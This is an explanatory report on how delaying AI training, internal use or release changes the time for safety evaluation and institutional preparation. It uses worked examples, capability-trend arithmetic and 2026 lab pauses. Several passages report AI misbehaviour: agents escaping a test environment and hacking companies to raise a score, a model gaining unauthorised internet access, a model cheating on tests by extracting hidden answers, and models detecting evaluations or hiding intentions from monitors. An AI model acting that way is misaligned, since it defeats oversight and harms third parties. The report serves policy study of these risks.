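# How delaying AI development or deployment changes the time available for evaluation and institutional preparation

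## What a delay is meant to provide time for

Proposals to delay artificial intelligence (AI) ask developers or governments to postpone the training, release or wide use of the most capable AI models. The delay is meant to give researchers time to test the models and try to make them safe. It is also meant to give public institutions, and everyone who runs software that a more capable model could attack, time to prepare. The best-known proposal of 2023 came in an open letter that the heads of the leading AI companies declined to sign. By September 2026 several of them were asking for a slowdown, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

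### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. To build one, developers collect huge amounts of text and other material, mostly from the internet, and process it on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. This first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert survey of the field. It produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. Pretraining often uses more computing power than any other stage. The survey's first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes a projection that the computing power for some pretraining runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

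Developers then fine-tune the base model on smaller, selected data sets and feedback on its answers, which takes less computing power and more human labour than the initial training. Other techniques let the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A growing share of capability gains now comes from these later steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers keep updating many systems after release. A model therefore has no single completion date, which makes it harder to say when a delay began.

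Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Staff at the leading companies have their models write software, analyse experiments and help develop the next generation of models, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains. This use can continue for as long as a company postpones a release.

At release, the developer builds the model into a product and sells access to it. It may also offer the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected users. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. In late 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025).

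### Evaluation and institutional preparation

Evaluation means testing a model for danger, starting with dangerous capabilities such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Testing is necessary because developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do. Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated pausing* that new abilities can appear that nobody intended. The tests are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, but released them with extra safeguards.

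Testers also look for unintended behaviour, meaning things a model does that nobody asked it to do. In the best-known case, from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs in which a model acts over many steps without supervision, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the models involved was not yet on sale, which shows that a dangerous model can cause harm while it is being tested, before its release. Tests have also become less reliable because some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety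 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

The last part of evaluation concerns safeguards, which include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring it after release. Testers attack these safeguards and count the failures. In 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time, according to the Second Key Update. Developers responded by layering several safeguards so that one failure does less harm, but each layer also has to be tested. The evaluation window is the time available for all of this evaluation, from when a model can first be tested until its release.

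Institutional preparation is the work that has to be done outside the laboratory. Legislators pass laws, and standards bodies agree on what counts as adequate testing. Regulators hire and train staff, auditors learn to check companies' claims, and governments draw up emergency plans. The most concrete task is patching software. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta who works on tests of hacking ability, wrote in July 2026 that frontier agents can now find and exploit flaws in real-world software. Maintainers need to fix these flaws before attackers get hold of such an agent. The preparation window is the time between the first credible warning of a capability and its wide availability.

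Institutions move slowly compared with AI, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Institutional preparation and evaluation also need different things. Legislators can draft a law on models that don't exist yet if they believe the warnings about them, but testers need the model itself or one that resembles it.

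### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 slowdown

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that AI research in general and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

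"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed using a pause of at least six months to develop both safety protocols and institutions. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance, so that systems meeting them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would speed up work on new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. That is a lot of institution-building for half a year, so the proposal depends heavily on the pause being able to last longer.

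Reactions to the letter were mixed, and no general pause followed. According to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that the letter contained "no literal proposals", and Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, doubted that there was "a single plug" to pull. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter hype. Other critics thought it drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased recommendations and misinformation. Amodei and Altman did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, published three years later.

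Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer pause whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, with more than 134,000 signatories, which asked for a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Neither proposal sets a fixed length for the delay, and the ban may never end.

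*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement issued in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signatories argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

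This is a more modest request than the one of 2023. The employees wanted a way to slow AI development but left open whether anyone should use it. OpenAI likewise wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories disagreed about whether slowing down would help. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give "much-needed time to make it go well". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported.

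Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developers never intended) would try to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

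His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access; companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue during all of this. He wrote that the question about the earlier proposal, in 2023, was always what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of that day could not deceive or act in the world to any serious degree. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying, and argues that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they used it well, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. According to The Indian Express'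 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the time for more careful operations inside the companies, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

The "year or two" is a demanding judgement. If the botnet counts as a critical level of capability, an extra year would at least double the time remaining on Amodei's own estimate. His argument about 2023 also implies, more generally, that a six-month delay can be worth little or a great deal, depending on whether the models available at the time resemble the ones people are worried about.

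*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In November, around the time Anthropic delayed some of its own training, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that a slowdown of a year or two falls well short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

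### The case against delay

Opponents of delay start with AI's potential benefits. Replying to the 2023 letter, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, argued that AI could bring enormous social and economic benefits and that a pause would let China gain an advantage. Amodei agrees about the benefits, and writes that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, disagreed with Amodei's advice and said "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

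Critics of a slowdown worry about different rivals. Smaller companies fear that it would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, puts his institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model when it begins "is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said much the same about a slowdown that the big laboratories arrange among themselves. President Trump has the opposite fear, that China would gain from American restraint.

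A freeze that binds everyone preserves the gap between leader and follower, as Bellamy complains, while one that binds only American companies lets others close it, as Trump complains. The two objections therefore can't both apply to the same freeze. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants to negotiate a freeze with China because a freeze on American companies alone would let others catch up.

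Another objection is that a delay might not teach anyone much. Amodei thought this about the 2023 proposal. His answer for 2026 is that current models are a "gold mine" for research, but this meets the objection only to the extent that companies spend the added months on that research. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is, which is a more awkward problem. If he is right, it will be hard to tell whether a slowdown has slowed anything, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

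Much of this disagreement depends on how much usable time a delay creates and for whom, which neither side has established. Suppose a company finishes a model and holds it back for six months. Its own testers gain six months with it, but outside evaluators gain only the part of that period in which the company gives them access. A hospital running vulnerable software gains nothing until somebody tells it what to repair. If another developer releases open weights of similar ability after three months, the hospital may have only those three months. Meanwhile, the company's researchers can use the model to build its successor.

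## Measuring a delay against what would have happened without it

The length of a delay depends on which event it delays, so the same six-month hold gives the hospital and the company different amounts of time. The company's testers can work until the company releases the model, while the hospital has until attackers can get an equally capable model from anyone to prepare.

Let F stand for a milestone, for example a model able to break into a typical hospital network. Write t(F) for the date on which a given actor reaches it, and t₀(F) for the date on which that actor would have reached it if nobody had delayed anything. Then

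delay at F = t(F) − t₀(F).

A model that arrives in June instead of April is two months late, even if its developer announced a pause of three.

### Whose date, and which milestone

Suppose that, without a delay, developer A finishes training a model on day 0 and releases it on day 60. A rival, B, reaches and releases the same capability on day 120. On day 240, a third developer publishes open weights of similar ability.

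Now suppose A holds its finished model back for an extra 90 days, until day 150. The length of the delay depends on whose access is measured. The public gets the capability only 60 days later than it otherwise would have, because B releases on day 120 whatever A does. The open weights still appear on day 240, so attackers who need a downloadable model are not delayed at all.

The measured delay also depends on the milestone. A developer that stops for six months reaches its next model six months late, but it may reach a later one with less delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the speed of research. Suppose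 this laboratory stops capability research for six months at the start, then resumes it with the usual share of its computing power. Gan's equations imply that it would reach the next milestone six months late but the final one, due after 18 months, only about 2.4 months late, because its stock of chips kept growing during the pause.

Gan sums up such a course in one number, the "lead used", which is the largest delay at any milestone:

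D = the largest value of t(F) − t₀(F) over all F.

Here the lead used is six months, even though the laboratory finishes only 2.4 months late. Gan measures it this way because a rival could overtake the laboratory while it is furthest behind schedule, and making up the time afterwards would not undo that. The scenario therefore limits the delay at every milestone to 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time. The lead used is a good measure for someone worried about rivals, but it is much less useful to a hospital, because a six-month delay at a harmless early milestone helps little if the dangerous model then arrives almost on time.

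### Four dates and two windows

Four dates matter for any capability: when a developer first trains a model that has it, when that developer releases the model, when anyone (possibly a rival) first releases the capability to the public, and finally when it becomes widely obtainable. Wide availability usually comes through open weights, which people can run without a provider's safeguards.

Outsiders rarely learn when a model was trained. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.) Anyone who dates a capability by its release therefore dates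 it too late.

The evaluation window is the time between the first two of these dates, which is 60 days in the example. The preparation window runs from a warning to the last date, so its length depends on who warns whom and when. If A tells the government and the makers of vulnerable software about its model on day 0, they have 240 days until the open weights appear. If they learn of it only when A releases it, they have 180 days. Both terms were devised for this report and are not established in the field.

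The table shows what happens to these dates if A delays and everyone else keeps to their schedule.

| What A does | A has the model | A releases it | First release by anyone | Open weights | A's evaluation window | From first existence to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | day 0 | day 60 | day 60 | day 240 | 60 days | 240 days |
| Trains 42 days later | day 42 | day 102 | day 102 | day 240 | 60 days | 198 days |
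| Holds release for 42 days | day 0 | day 102 | day 102 | day 240 | 102 days | 240 days |
| Holds release for 90 days | day 0 | day 150 | day 120 | day 240 | 150 days | 240 days |

The 42-day training delay gives A's testers no extra time with this model, because they both start and finish 42 days later. A can still use the delay for work that doesn't need the new model, such as improving computer security or doing safety research on older models. For outsiders, the time between the capability first existing and becoming available to everyone shrinks from 240 to 198 days, because the open weights still arrive on the same date. That leaves 42 fewer days in which anyone could test defences on a real model or use it to convince a sceptical legislator.

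The loss is smaller if the warning doesn't depend on the model, because a government that acts on a good forecast can begin preparing before A has trained anything. The loss disappears if the others are delayed along with A, perhaps because they copy its methods or train on its models' answers. If B and the open-weight developer are both delayed by 42 days, the interval is 240 days again and everything happens 42 days later.

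A 42-day release hold lengthens A's evaluation window from 60 to 102 days. Outsiders still have 240 days to prepare if A warns them on day 0. But if A says nothing until it releases the model, the hold delays their warning by 42 days and cuts their preparation window from 180 days to 138. Holding the model without warning anyone can therefore leave the hospital less prepared than releasing it promptly, although it also keeps the model away from the public for longer.

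### Why nobody observes the original date

In an invented example, t₀ is given. In a real case, the delay prevents the undelayed outcome from happening, so t₀ has to be estimated, and the usual estimates can mislead.

An announced schedule is the most obvious baseline. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was moving the start of pretraining for its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches takes the filing and Amodei's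 announcement to describe the same delay. If so, the announced delay is the full delay, but if November was already a postponed date, the full delay is longer. Tech Trenches believes there was a delay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but this is not evidence of the delay's length.

Ordinary schedule slips also make it harder to measure how much delay a safety decision caused. Suppose company A announces a 42-day training delay for safety reasons, but a late chip shipment would have held up training for 30 of those days anyway. The safety decision then caused 12 days of delay. A company that wants credit for its caution has some reason to measure the delay from the optimistic date, which ignores the late shipment. It could make its claim easier to check by giving its schedule to an outside auditor before deciding on a delay and recording slips as they occur.

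An auditor at A cannot determine what B was going to do. B plans to release on day 120, but A can at best guess at that plan, and B can change it. If B had been ready to release on day 70, A's 90-day hold delays public availability by only 10 days. If B sees A waiting and decides to wait until day 150 as well, the same hold delays it by the full 90 days.

Forecasters can avoid relying on anyone's plans by extending the past trend, but that trend has changed too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, a milestone that would have been 12 months away is six months away. If Anthropic then delays by six weeks,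 it reaches the milestone after seven and a half months, and someone still using the old trend will conclude that it arrived four and a half months early.

Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the undelayed date of the same milestone is anywhere from four to about nine months away, a spread more than three times as long as the six-week delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range.

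All this makes small delays hard to verify, but a training run postponed by six weeks still happens six weeks later than it would have. Outsiders can mostly check only t(F), the actual date, so giving a range for t₀(F), the date without the delay, is more honest than giving a single date.

### From calendar time to capability time

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. One can also compare a delay with the pace of progress by asking how much more capable the best models would have become in the meantime.

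The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run by itself. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

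Over 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) recalls in introducing a larger set of tasks. More recent versions of the chart show a doubling about every four months. The conversion is then a division:

doublings forgone = length of the delay ÷ doubling time.

If the doubling time is four months, or about 122 days, a 42-day delay is roughly a third of a doubling. Over that time, the best models would have become able to handle tasks about 27 percent longer. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, the same delay was only a fifth of a doubling. In the invented example, B trails A by 120 days, or one doubling. The open weights come 240 days after A's model first exists. By then, if the trend holds, the best models can do tasks four times as long.

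METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the best model can do a 40-hour task today, six more weeks of progress at that rate, or 0.38 of a doubling, would take it to about 52 hours.

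These figures are less exact than they look. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less precise. The model cheated on its tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

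Much of the trouble came from a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set METR used until the autumn were 16 hours or longer, and METR declared readings above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks. The doubling time is more reliable than any single reading because it draws on many models, so it is good enough for a rough conversion, but a company's six-week delay would not be visible on the chart.

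The tasks also come with unusually clear instructions, and a program can score most of the results. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results from real work are also lower, even on tasks much shorter than a working week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents alone completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March.

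In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that METR's chart badly overstates both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. His claim about speed matters more here, because converting a delay into doublings requires the rate of improvement but not the level. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which supports using the rate more widely. But Naam reads OpenAI's data from June to October as showing much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate. The safe reading is that six weeks corresponds to about a third of a doubling on software tasks that a program can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for research that takes judgement.

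Dividing by a doubling time also assumes a steady pace. In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates because each model speeds up the research that produces the next. The scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. On Gan's equations, AI progresses about 2 percent of the distance between the two in the first six weeks and about 31 percent in the last six. These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. But if progress feeds on itself like this, a six-week delay near the end holds back far more capability than the same delay at the start.

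### Pauses, slower rates and conditional stops

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when a country or group of countries develops AI above a stated level of capability. Measures that fit this definition produce quite different delays.

The delay grows by one day for each day of a pause and stops growing when the pause ends. If A halts work for 42 days and then returns to its old pace, its next two models are each 42 days late, unless A makes up some of the time. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, and regards it as a stopgap.

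Delay grows for as long as work proceeds at a slower pace. Suppose A has 84 days of work left on its model and proceeds at two-thirds of its usual pace. The work takes 126 days, so the model is 42 days late, and someone who looked only at that model could not tell the slowdown from a 42-day pause. But if A stays at the slower pace, a successor that also needs 84 days of work starts 42 days late and finishes 84 days late.

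Two rules that slow AI development can also delay different milestones. The AI Futures Project offers one rule that requires companies to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. Another lets them use only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. In the project's own modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the computing rule at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. Calling either rule "a slowdown of a year" would leave out which milestones it delays by a year.

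With a conditional stop, development waits until the developer meets some requirement, such as passing a safety test, so nobody knows beforehand how long the delay will be. If A's model passes in 10 days, the delay is 10 days, but if A needs 200 days, B gets there first. Gan proves a related point about regulation. When a rule fixes in advance how a company divides its computing power, it also fixes the dates on which new capabilities arrive, however well or badly the safety research goes. A cap on risk instead lets those dates move until the company has done enough safety research.

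Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. As Tech Trenches complains, Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress.

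## Delaying training

Postponing a training run also postpones everything that depends on the resulting model, including its use by the developer's staff, its release to customers, and the successor it would have helped build. Testers gain no time with the new model, so the developer has to spend the delay on work that doesn't require that model.

Some of that work has to come before training anyway. The clearest example is protecting the weights, because improving security after a theft doesn't take the copy away from the thief. Developers also need to correct the training data beforehand, since a developer that discovers too late what the model learned from the data may have to train it again. Researchers can also study existing models and write new tests before training, although tests tried only on weaker models may miss what a stronger one can do.

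The effect also depends on which stage of training the developer postpones. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A developer that pauses reinforcement learning already has a partly trained model, which its researchers can examine if security rules allow it, whereas a developer that postpones pretraining has no new model to study. In 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning.

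### Anthropic postpones pretraining

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January so that it could better protect the next model's weights and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and development and kept selling finished models. Tech Trenches notes that it released two new versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, although it was holding back some newer models.

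Anthropic reports using much of the time to reassign staff. In the months before the announcement, it transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), and it was transferring more than 100 others. It began requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access. It was also reviewing its pretraining data and the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which is useful only if done before training starts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said the delay had also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

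That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious and how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. A company can also move staff to security while training on schedule. A delay makes the move easier, because the people who would have run the training have less to do. If they stay in their new jobs, the teams that build models will be smaller and later models may also be delayed, so the transfers could matter more than the six weeks.

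The delay was still running when Amodei announced it. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause was already over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The company decided to pause because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules call "Critical".

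Besides pausing training, OpenAI responded to the attack by suspending every job in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later set up a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many Astra jobs still had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better-protected systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI used them to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked before it attempted the large run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

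During the pauses, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network security, removed unneeded access rights from staff and programs, and had testers attack the new defenses. It also expanded its monitoring. Automatic classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

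This monitoring increases the computing power needed for the inference it covers by an estimated 20 percent. If OpenAI is limited by its supply of chips, it can run about a sixth less of that inference on the same chips, and this reduction continues after the pause ends. The monitoring may also miss things. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model that knows it is being watched can learn to conceal its intentions in its reasoning.

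Despite the August work, there was another escape on 20 September, about three weeks after the big run restarted. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of at most 11 days.

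During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and the company fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them. This work also helped people outside the company, including anyone who runs a web server.

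It is less clear how secure OpenAI's systems became. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

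OpenAI's pauses also delayed evaluation work. In August, some safety research had to wait for better-protected systems, although OpenAI moved it there before other work. The September halt stopped evaluations as well as training. When a model is dangerous even inside the laboratory, the measures that contain it can also prevent testers from accessing it.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

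According to Tech Trenches, METR thinks that about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress comes from the company's own use of AI. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old pace would fall back to about 1.2 times its old pace if it stopped using AI. Several proposals therefore let a developer train a new model on schedule but limit how soon it can use that model to build a better one.

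Anthropic is trying a short delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research during that time if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. This gives researchers two weeks to study the model before it can influence its successor.

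Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability and let a regulator extend the wait. Mynavi News reports that he also wants developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model and again before they use it internally. Under his proposal, authorities could block either step if the risk to society was unacceptable. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, and that even a limited wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

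A 60-day wait for a new model sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 25 percent faster, 60 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 48 days with the new one, so researchers lose 12 days. They lose time again with each later model, and each model that arrives late also starts speeding up research late.

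Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development to estimate how long a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The longer wait is less effective per day, since it is more than four times as long but causes only about 3.4 times the delay. These estimates depend on how strongly AI is assumed to speed up research. If the effect is weaker in reality, researchers lose less by using an older AI model and the delay is shorter.

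Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, researchers would have to work with much older models. If models improved smoothly and their time horizon doubled every four months, a 14-day-old model could handle tasks about 92 percent as long as the newest model could. A 60-day-old model could handle tasks about 71 percent as long, and a nine-month-old model about 21 percent. In practice, new models are released at intervals, so the gap at any moment could be larger or smaller.

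If a company had to wait nine months before using a new model for its own research, it would probably release the model to the public first. That would give society time to respond before the model contributed to something more powerful. The wait would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. The rule would slow development most if AI is accelerating research, so people who doubt that it is should expect the rule to change little and have less reason to oppose it.

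All these waits are difficult to check. Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and which as capability research, and Tech Trenches complains that the company's announcement mentions nobody who checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a version that is easier to verify. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or swarms of agents, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

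The hash would prove that the weights existed on a certain date and that the company later used the same version. The auditor would still need to see what the company's computers were doing in between to check that nobody had used the weights.

### Four ways for a government to slow development

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose, starting with the easiest to enforce. The rules add time at different points in development.

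A temporary pause immediately adds time for evaluation and institutional preparation, at whatever level of capability companies have reached. In its simplest form, the pause would require companies to spend all their computing power on customers, which would give their safety researchers plenty of time but no computing power. The project would like to reserve some for them but thinks it would be hard to tell safety research from capability research.

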